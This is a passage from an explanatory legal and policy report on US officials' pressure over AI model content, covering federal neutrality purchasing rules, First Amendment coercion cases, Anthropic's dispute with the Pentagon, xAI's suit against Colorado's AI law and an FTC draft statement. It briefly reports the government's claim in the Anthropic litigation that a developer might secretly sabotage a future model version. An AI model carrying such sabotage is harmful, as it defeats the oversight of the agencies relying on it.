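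In their comments on the March draft, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality technically, and that a rule cannot demand neutrality while naming one disfavoured viewpoint. The first objection is too strong for a rule that names the sides and the task, but it was sound against GSA's draft clause, which named neither. GSA partly answered the second objection by removing the reference to DEI.

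They were more broadly concerned that the administration was using purchasing to make AI companies serve its political goals. They cited the president's instruction to agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which arose from a separate dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vague terms make such pressure easier because an official can threaten a contract without identifying a false or slanted answer. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT, a technology-policy group, thought the autumn clause struck a better balance and left less room for political misuse, though he thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

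The rule's accuracy provision is a sensible purchasing standard, and its disclosure provision would be useful even to an administration with the opposite politics. A secret test for ideology is much harder to defend. If a future administration decided that scepticism about climate policy was "unsolicited ideological content", the present administration's supporters would probably want to see the definition and the test.

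### Have vendors changed their models?

There is no public record so far of an agency rejecting a model or ending a contract because the model failed the neutrality principle, and no major developer has publicly attributed a specific change in a model's answers to the order. Some of this may be happening unreported, since agencies and vendors can negotiate privately and a company has little reason to disclose that it failed a federal test.

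The order may have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their own bias tests, which they did after the order and before OMB's memorandum. The memorandum gave pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test, the method Anthropic had used the month before. But both companies also had commercial reasons to reassure users who suspected them of bias.

The order does not seem to have made commercial models neutral. In The Washington Post's mid-2026 test, a year after President Trump signed the order, GPT-5.5 still gave only left-leaning arguments on most of the contested questions. The Post did not test the versions that federal employees use, which may have different system prompts, and no agency appears to have published test results for them.

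## Can officials change a model's content policy by pressure alone?

A developer can change a content policy by adding a line to a system prompt, and people outside the company may never find out. Officials who dislike an answer can therefore sometimes get it changed without a law or a contract, by writing a letter, opening an investigation or attacking the company in public. The company may decide that one political answer isn't worth a fight with the government.

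Some pressure from officials is lawful. A president may call a chatbot biased, and a health agency may tell a developer that its model gives bad advice about vaccines. But the First Amendment forbids officials from coercing people to suppress or change speech by threatening to use government power against them. In 1963 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors lists of publications it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor withdrew the listed publications, and the Court treated the result as censorship.

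### When persuasion becomes coercion

The National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, who had supervised New York's banks and insurers. It alleged that after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in 2018, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law against policies that broke it, but she could not use her enforcement power to make insurers punish the NRA for its advocacy.

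Courts weigh four factors, none of which is decisive alone, to tell an official's threat from an argument: how the official worded the message, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it is for anyone other than the target of the pressure to sue. Missouri, Louisiana and five social-media users sued over the Biden administration's repeated and sometimes angry requests that platforms remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so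 before many of the contacts, and the plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, but the contacts had mostly ended, and the platforms might have kept their rules anyway.

Chatbot users would find standing even harder to prove than people whose posts were deleted, who at least know what was removed and when. Someone who gets a bland answer about a president can't know what the model would have written if no official had called the developer. The developer knows about the call and has standing if the threat was aimed at it, but it may prefer to comply quietly.

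### Missouri's letters and the House inquiry

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, he told OpenAI that ChatGPT's ranking was "objectively" wrong. He cited the US embassy's move to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. He threatened to investigate the company for misrepresentation to consumers.

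Under *Vullo*, this looks more like coercion than persuasion, because Bailey had the power to investigate and threatened to use it. His best defence is that a company may be deceiving its customers if it advertises impartial answers and secretly tilts them, and that an official can't find out without requesting documents. But his only evidence of deception was the ranking itself, and Trump's place in a ranking of presidents is a matter of opinion, even though the embassy's move is a fact.

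Bailey never sued. FIRE assumes that his threat put OpenAI under considerable pressure but offers no evidence that the company changed an answer. It points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials violated the First Amendment by nudging platforms.

Companies can challenge this kind of inquiry before they are fined. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. The judges thought he had probably opened the investigation in retaliation for the group's reporting about X.

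In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had coerced them into suppressing lawful speech in AI products. He did not write to xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was then working for the Trump administration.

Jordan requested evidence in his letters, which did not establish that any official had made a company change a model. The administration's best-known contact with developers was a public event at the White House in July 2023, where seven companies made voluntary commitments that included research on avoiding harmful bias. If officials did not use threats to get those commitments, getting them would count as persuasion under *Vullo*, though private messages could change that conclusion.

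An official inquiry into whether companies were pressured can itself put pressure on them, but courts tolerate more from legislators than from regulators. In 2023 a federal appeals court found no coercion when Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book about COVID-19, partly because a single senator had no power to penalise the company.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

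The most important AI case about official pressure began with a dispute over military uses, not political slant. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce them by technical means.

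In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The Pentagon answered that a vendor should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

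On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

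Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of them.

| | California trial court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Measures under review | The president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under an older defence statute | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
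| Was Anthropic a "supply chain risk"? | No | Yes |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The designation stands |

### Why the courts disagreed

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy caused the harm.

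Katsas concluded from the order of events that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. Officials acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

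Lin found that the contract terms alone could not explain what officials did. The same two limits had applied for two years while the government praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Officials raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The Pentagon's four-page justification cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote that justification, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

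Michael's memorandum is the strongest evidence for Lin's view because it lists public statements among the reasons for distrust. Her reading of the complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military is weaker. She took it to refer to publicity, but Trump's next words were about forcing the Pentagon to obey the company's terms of service, which suggests he meant hard bargaining.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. In the March *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin noted that the president's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. A dispute about autonomous weapons could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, which was the only question before the D.C. Circuit, but it doesn't explain why the ban would apply to an arts agency's website.

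The government's security argument changed during the litigation. Officials first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Once Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, they argued that it might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Katsas gave more weight to the uncertainty about how AI will change. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him at the May hearing: "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". It also helped the government's case that, according to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

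The D.C. Circuit judges also split over the 2018 statute, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the statute requires no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Henderson thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion through deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could make ordinary licence terms count as security risks.

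On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

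### What a developer can learn from a dispute over weapons

Anthropic's two limits restricted what the military could do with Claude. Neither concerned political neutrality, though Trump's word "woke" makes the case sound like a fight over political bias. A model could pass every test of political balance even if its maker prohibited its use in weapons.

Some lawyers think the two kinds of dispute overlap. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden argues that the Pentagon was in effect demanding a retrained model. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of values, so in Özden's view an order to change those values would be compelled speech, like the order to design wedding websites in *303 Creative*. That argument would also protect a developer's political content policy, but it fits this case poorly. The court record describes the two limits as contract terms,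 and Anthropic could have deleted them without retraining Claude. Özden infers that the government version of Claude would also have refused some requests, which is plausible but unproven.

Brown (2026) describes the wider disagreement in *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*. FIRE, the Cato Institute and other groups told the court that Claude is "fundamentally expressive", so a demand to remove its safeguards is a demand to change speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein replied that the government must be free to reject a tool because it dislikes the output, and he thinks First Amendment protection for the output would make that impossible. He agreed that officials may not punish Anthropic for its public statements. Both courts based their retaliation rulings on those statements, so neither ruling establishes a right to design a model in a particular way.

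The two rulings protect developers unevenly. Suppose a developer refuses an agency's request for a model that never mentions systemic racism. Under either ruling, the agency may buy from someone else. If officials then ban the developer from all federal work and tell contractors to avoid it, Lin's reasoning would help the developer, provided that it had defended its policy in public and officials had attacked it for doing so. A developer that had kept quiet would have no public advocacy to cite, and would have to persuade a court that its design choices are speech.

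Katsas's reasoning suggests that officials could protect themselves by putting the demand in a draft contract, waiting for the refusal and citing only the refusal. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises both the flimsy security allegations and the officials' hostile posts. The posts are much easier to avoid than the allegations, and an official who avoided them would leave a court less evidence of motive.

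The majority's reading of the 2018 statute also makes a threat of designation more credible. Katsas and Rao took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and a model trained to refuse certain requests arguably does that more directly than a contract. Officials would have trouble describing a slanted benefits chatbot as a threat to national security, and judges might defer to them less outside the military. But the statute covers federal purchasing broadly, and most companies would prefer not to be the first to test its limits in court. Anthropic told Lin that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), a law professor who supported Anthropic said other firms might avoid the company for fear of becoming the next target.

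### Proposals to expose or forbid pressure

FIRE's proposed SMART Act would make federal officials disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about content moderation, and FIRE wants states to pass similar laws. A dated record of who asked for what would make it easier to trace a policy change to an official, which was the main difficulty in *Murthy*. Disclosure rules would need exceptions for contacts about crimes in progress or unpatched security flaws. They would do little about threats that are already public, such as the measures Hegseth announced on X.

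In its March 2026 legislative framework for AI, the White House asked Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate what those platforms tell people. These recommendations are not law, and even if enacted they would not apply to a state attorney general like Bailey. People would also dispute whether an official's reasons were partisan or ideological. In Anthropic's case, Trump complained about a left-wing company, while his lawyers defended the decision as one about military risk.

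A right to redress would still matter, because victims of official pressure can seldom recover money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people can't sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless Congress allows it. State officials can claim immunity if the law was unclear when they acted. A lower court granted Vullo that immunity in 2025, after the NRA's unanimous victory in the Supreme Court. An executive order that President Trump signed on his first day back in office forbids federal officials to abridge speech unconstitutionally, but it gives nobody a right to sue.

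## Does an anti-discrimination law force developers to build in a demographic filter?

The Trump administration, which wants to keep ideology out of AI models, accuses Colorado of inserting it. The administration and xAI argue that the state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems effectively ordered developers to build a demographic filter. Colorado has since passed a replacement, but critics could say the same of any anti-discrimination law that covers AI, because a company can hardly prevent unfair treatment of a group without checking how its system treats that group.

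### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or several other characteristics. The definition excludes a company's own tests for discrimination and systems it uses solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

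The main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about someone or are a substantial factor in one. Under the act, consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, loans and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The duties therefore did not apply to an image generator drawing a pope or a chatbot answering a question about the death penalty. A general-purpose model could be covered if, for example, an employer used it to rank job applicants.

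If a property company bought a tool that scored prospective tenants, the act called the tool's maker a developer and the property company a deployer, and gave duties to both. The developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination in the tool's intended and contracted uses. It had to summarize the training data for the property company, disclose the tool's known limitations, and explain how it had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. It also had to publish a short statement on how it managed these risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and its known customers.

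The property company also had to use reasonable care. Unless it was small, it needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment of the tool's effects. It had to tell applicants that it was using AI, give rejected applicants the main reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

These duties set no quota and named no measure of fairness. A developer that met the documentation requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and xAI puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

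### What xAI said compliance would do to Grok

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024 while objecting that it regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it, called it "really problematic". The legislature could not agree on a rewrite in 2025 and instead postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026.

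xAI told the court that to comply it would have to retrain or constrain Grok. It might have to change what information the model includes in its answers, add guardrails or give some training data more weight. It took examples from the research literature. One technique adds "she worked as an engineer" to a training set that contains "he worked as an engineer". Others rewrite the system prompt, suppress the parts of the network that contribute most to biased outputs, or reward unbiased answers during reinforcement learning. According to xAI, users would lose "statistically accurate explanations" that might lead to worse outcomes for a protected group.

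These techniques all exist, but the act did not require any of them, and it covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those about credit, jobs and housing. Its business terms do not, and it reports that customers use Grok in health care, legal services and finance. xAI could have adjusted a version for those customers without changing the public chatbot. xAI responds that both products run on the same model and that retraining would take a large investment. But a separate system prompt or fine-tuned version would often be enough, as with models sold to federal agencies.

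### Six constitutional claims

xAI's main free-speech claim is that designing Grok is expression, so the state may not make xAI redesign it, any more than it could rewrite the message of a parade. It adds that users have a right to Grok's unaltered answers. It also argues that the act discriminated by subject, because it burdened outputs about jobs and loans but not outputs about protein folding, and by viewpoint, because the diversity exemption let companies create the disparities that Colorado approved of.

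In a separate free-speech claim, xAI objects to the required documents because describing how it reduces "algorithmic discrimination" would force it to adopt the state's definition of a contested term. It suggests that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. Such tests would show the public how a model behaves, but not what its developer had known or tried.

Two of xAI's claims concern trade between states. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI might be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan. xAI argues that Colorado was regulating deals made entirely elsewhere, and that even if it could, the burden on national commerce far outweighed any local benefit. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, most of which came from pigs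 raised in other states. xAI replies that Colorado's act directly controlled out-of-state transactions, rather than just affecting them.

xAI also calls the act too vague. It asks whether "historical discrimination" includes the prejudice that Irish and Italian immigrants met in the nineteenth century, and the text gives no answer. Its complaint about "reasonable care" is less convincing, since courts apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases all the time.

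The last claim is based on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when states can treat people differently by race or sex. xAI says the act gave it a choice between leaving Grok as it was and risking liability for any disparity, or building a system to increase diversity, which would be exempt. It argues that a state that rewards companies for racial preferences must meet strict scrutiny, and that Colorado had published no findings that could justify those preferences.

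### The Justice Department's argument

The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April 2026, under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it enter equal-protection cases of general public importance. The Justice Department (2026) announced that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. Its legal argument, which is more careful, is that the act compelled discrimination through the duty of care and authorised it through the diversity exemption (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

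The claim that the act compels a demographic filter depends on a prediction about how companies behave. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's objection that the act made companies prevent the mere "risk" of unequal outcomes. Almost any tool will select some groups more often than others. The prediction is that a company that must monitor those differences, and fears a penalty for them, will adjust the tool until they disappear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's conclusion that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

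The Supreme Court has taken this worry seriously. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates and the city feared a lawsuit. The Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. In 2015 the Court allowed housing claims based on unequal effects but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone could push companies into using quotas. The Justice Department appears to have had that warning in mind when it argued that Colorado's act imposed liability based on "statistics alone", as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports.

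### Did the act regulate decisions or answers?

The simplest reply is that Colorado was regulating decisions about people, not what chatbots say. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race can't defend himself by saying he did it in words, and the same should be true if he relies on a model's written recommendation.

The act also excluded chatbots that provide information and answer questions from its high-risk category, but only if their use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. This condition was the closest the act came to a content mandate. It probably had little effect, because a chatbot without such a policy was still not high-risk unless its output played a substantial part in a consequential decision. Chatbots whose output did play such a part were not excluded, whatever their policy.

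xAI has a better point about how far "substantial factor" reached. It covered any content about a person that someone used as a basis for a consequential decision, which could include a summary of a job applicant's writing sample. But xAI's example of a judge who uses AI to list applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet is less persuasive. The act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, and even if a general-purpose model like Grok did not qualify, reasonable care would demand very little for a spreadsheet that poses no foreseeable risk.

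Another reply is that the act rests on a decades-old legal idea, disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the requirements violated the Civil Rights Act, and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

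Under that statute, a gap between groups does not by itself prove a violation. The worker must show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with a smaller gap.

Colorado's act did not spell out these steps, but its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only an "unlawful" impact. On the most natural reading, that word brings in existing law and its defences, so statistics alone would not have been enough. The act's sponsors later tried to make this clearer with a bill that would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that violates existing anti-discrimination law. The bill did not become law. It supports this reading of the original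 act, but also suggests that the original wording was unclear.

xAI itself relies on the older laws when it argues that Colorado's act had little benefit. It says that federal statutes and their state equivalents "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas, and it lists lawsuits over AI tools for hiring, tenant screening and insurance claims. If that is right, companies already had reason to check their tools for disparities before Colorado acted. Colorado did add the duty to act before anyone was harmed, and it applied that duty to developers as well as to the employers and landlords who use their tools.

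If the federal argument is right that a duty to avoid unjustified disparities amounts to compelled discrimination, the federal rule from *Griggs* is in doubt along with the state law. The administration might welcome that result, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

### Would a demographic filter have complied?

The crudest demographic filter in a hiring tool would add points to every woman's score. Federal law has prohibited this since 1991, when it banned adjusting the results of employment tests, or using different pass marks, by race, sex, religion or national origin.

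Such a filter would also have counted as algorithmic discrimination against men under Colorado's act, because the definition protected every race and both sexes. xAI cites a study in which Anthropic researchers found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. A Colorado employer that relied on a model with that tendency would have had a duty to address it.

The diversity exemption is the main obstacle to this reply. xAI reads it as permission to prefer some groups when selecting people. The text is narrower, since it refers to expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, as a company does when it advertises a job at more colleges. Expansion had to be the tool's sole purpose, so a tool that also selected people from the pool would not have qualified. Still, "participant pool" is loose enough that a university might have described its entering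 class as one. The exemption also did not override other laws, including federal bans on such preferences.

An employer that found a disparity had options other than a filter. It could remove a question unrelated to the job, retrain the tool on better records of performance, or stop using the tool for that decision. A developer could correct a biased measurement without deciding in advance how many people from each group should succeed.

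### When correcting a disparity improves accuracy

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump warned that Colorado's act might force models "to produce false results". Whether an anti-discrimination duty has that effect depends on why results differ between demographic groups.

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and a tool selects 40 from A and 20 from B. B's selection rate is half of A's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible disparate impact. The tool fails. Count an error whenever it rejects a qualified person or selects an unqualified one, and compare two situations that would look identical to someone who saw only the selection rates:

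| | Qualified people (A and B) | Errors at 40 and 20 | Correction | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool underrates group B | 40 and 40 | 20 | Select 40 and 40 | 0 |
| The tool is right | 40 and 20 | 0 | Select 30 and 30 | 20 |

In the top row, everyone the tool selected was qualified, but it missed 20 qualified people in group B. Selecting them makes the outcome more equal and more accurate. In the bottom row, the tool made no mistakes, so equalising the numbers means rejecting 10 qualified people from A and accepting 10 unqualified people from B. Even passing the four-fifths test with the same 60 places would require selecting about 33 people from A and 27 from B, which creates 14 errors.

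The number of places matters too. If the employer in the top row can take only 60 people, it must turn away 20 of the 80 who are qualified. Choosing 30 from each group shares those rejections equally but does not reduce them.

Existing disparate-impact law is designed to separate these situations. In the top row, the employer can't justify a tool that overlooks qualified people. In the bottom row, the employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures ability to do the job. The law in effect requires false results only if officials ignore that defence, or if employers think the defence is too expensive to prove and so equalise the numbers to be safe.

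The defence is often hard to prove. An employer sees how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. Its records may also be biased. If supervisors had underrated 20 capable workers from group B, a tool trained on those ratings would predict them accurately but underrate the same workers, so it would seem to belong in the bottom row when it really belonged in the top one.

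This makes the Justice Department's prediction plausible, but nobody enforced the act, so there is no evidence of how often companies would have simply balanced the numbers instead of fixing faulty tools.

### Why no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness

Real tools make mistakes in both groups, and then people can disagree about fairness even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose 40 people in A and 20 in B are qualified, and the tool again selects 40 and 20. This time, only 30 of those it selects from A and 15 of those from B are qualified.

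| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 20% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 75% (30 of 40) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Share of qualified people selected | 75% (30 of 40) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 17% (10 of 60) | 6% (5 of 80) |

The employer can fairly claim that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that those selected are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified person from A is almost three times as likely to be selected as one from B, and B's overall selection rate is still half of A's.

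The developer can't fix this just by tuning the tool more carefully. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *v* the share of those selected who are qualified, and *t* the share of qualified people the tool selects. The share of unqualified people it selects is then:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person. Alexandra Chouldechova published this finding in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar one for risk scores the same year. A perfect tool would meet the last three measures in the table but would still select the groups at different rates whenever *p* differed.

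A fairness duty conflicts with accuracy most directly when it requires equal selection rates for groups that really differ in what the tool is supposed to measure. A duty to give qualified people in each group equal chances would not make a perfect tool less accurate, though it can make an imperfect one somewhat less accurate. Colorado's act left the choice of fairness measure to existing law and to any rules the attorney general might write. xAI had reason to complain, because researchers have proposed dozens of measures and a developer could not know which one an official would apply. But an employer that uses a written exam instead of a model faces the same problem, and courts have dealt with it for half a century.

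### The law that replaced it

Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, about five weeks after xAI sued. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that it had broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but in March, before xAI went to court, a working group that Polis had convened proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

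The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It keeps much of the old act's protection for individuals but drops the provisions that xAI and the Justice Department attacked most strongly.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
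| Risk programme and yearly assessment | Required of most deployers | None |
| Developer's documents | Include tests for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks |
| Rights after a bad outcome | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Chatbot exclusion | Depends on a policy against discriminatory or harmful content | Depends on a policy against use in consequential decisions, and on how the company markets the product |
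| Time to fix a violation | No fixed period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The revised chatbot exclusion drops the old act's only reference to what a chatbot's content policy should prohibit. A developer can now qualify for it by keeping its chatbot out of hiring, lending and similar decisions, regardless of what the chatbot outputs about race or sex.

Discrimination by AI is still illegal in Colorado. The new act confirms that people can sue developers and deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide liability according to each company's fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. A developer of a hiring tool therefore has good reason to test it for bias, but no separate state duty to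 do so.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The court has not decided whether Colorado's act compelled a demographic filter. On 27 April 2026, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to begin any investigation or enforcement. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which is due within 28 days of the state's final rules. The order's wording does not limit the pause to one company, although Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting xAI.

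The old act's start date of 30 June passed during the pause. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. By 16 November the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. The only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

The new act gives Weiser until 1 January 2027 to issue the main rules. If he meets that deadline, xAI will have to file by the end of January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the suit could delay the act. The existing order suspends only enforcement, not the act itself, but it also covers violations that happen during the pause. As the order is worded, the state could not later penalise a company for ignoring the new act in January, even if xAI lost.

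If xAI continues, it will need to amend its complaint, because the duty of care and the diversity exemption will be gone. It could still challenge the required documents and the act's reach beyond Colorado, though the documents no longer have to use the state's definition of discrimination. The Justice Department has less left to challenge, because both of its claims depended on the repealed provisions. To continue its argument, it would have to challenge the older state laws that the new act leaves in place and argue openly that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional.

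## Is it deceptive to steer a model without telling users?

The Justice Department challenged Colorado's law on constitutional grounds, but the administration has also tried to override such laws with a consumer-protection statute. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", preempts, or displaces, certain state laws. The order targeted state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). In a letter to the FTC, TechFreedom (2026) calculated that the explanation was due by 11 March.

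The FTC did not release its nine-page draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), until 1 July. Its commissioners approved the draft by two votes to none. The draft covers more than state laws. The agency argues that a company may be deceiving its users whenever it deliberately steers a model toward an objective they neither asked for nor expect, whatever its reason.

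An FTC policy statement explains how the agency interprets a law that already binds companies. It creates no new duties, and courts can interpret the law differently. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, calls such statements the FTC's least binding tool.

### From advertising to deception

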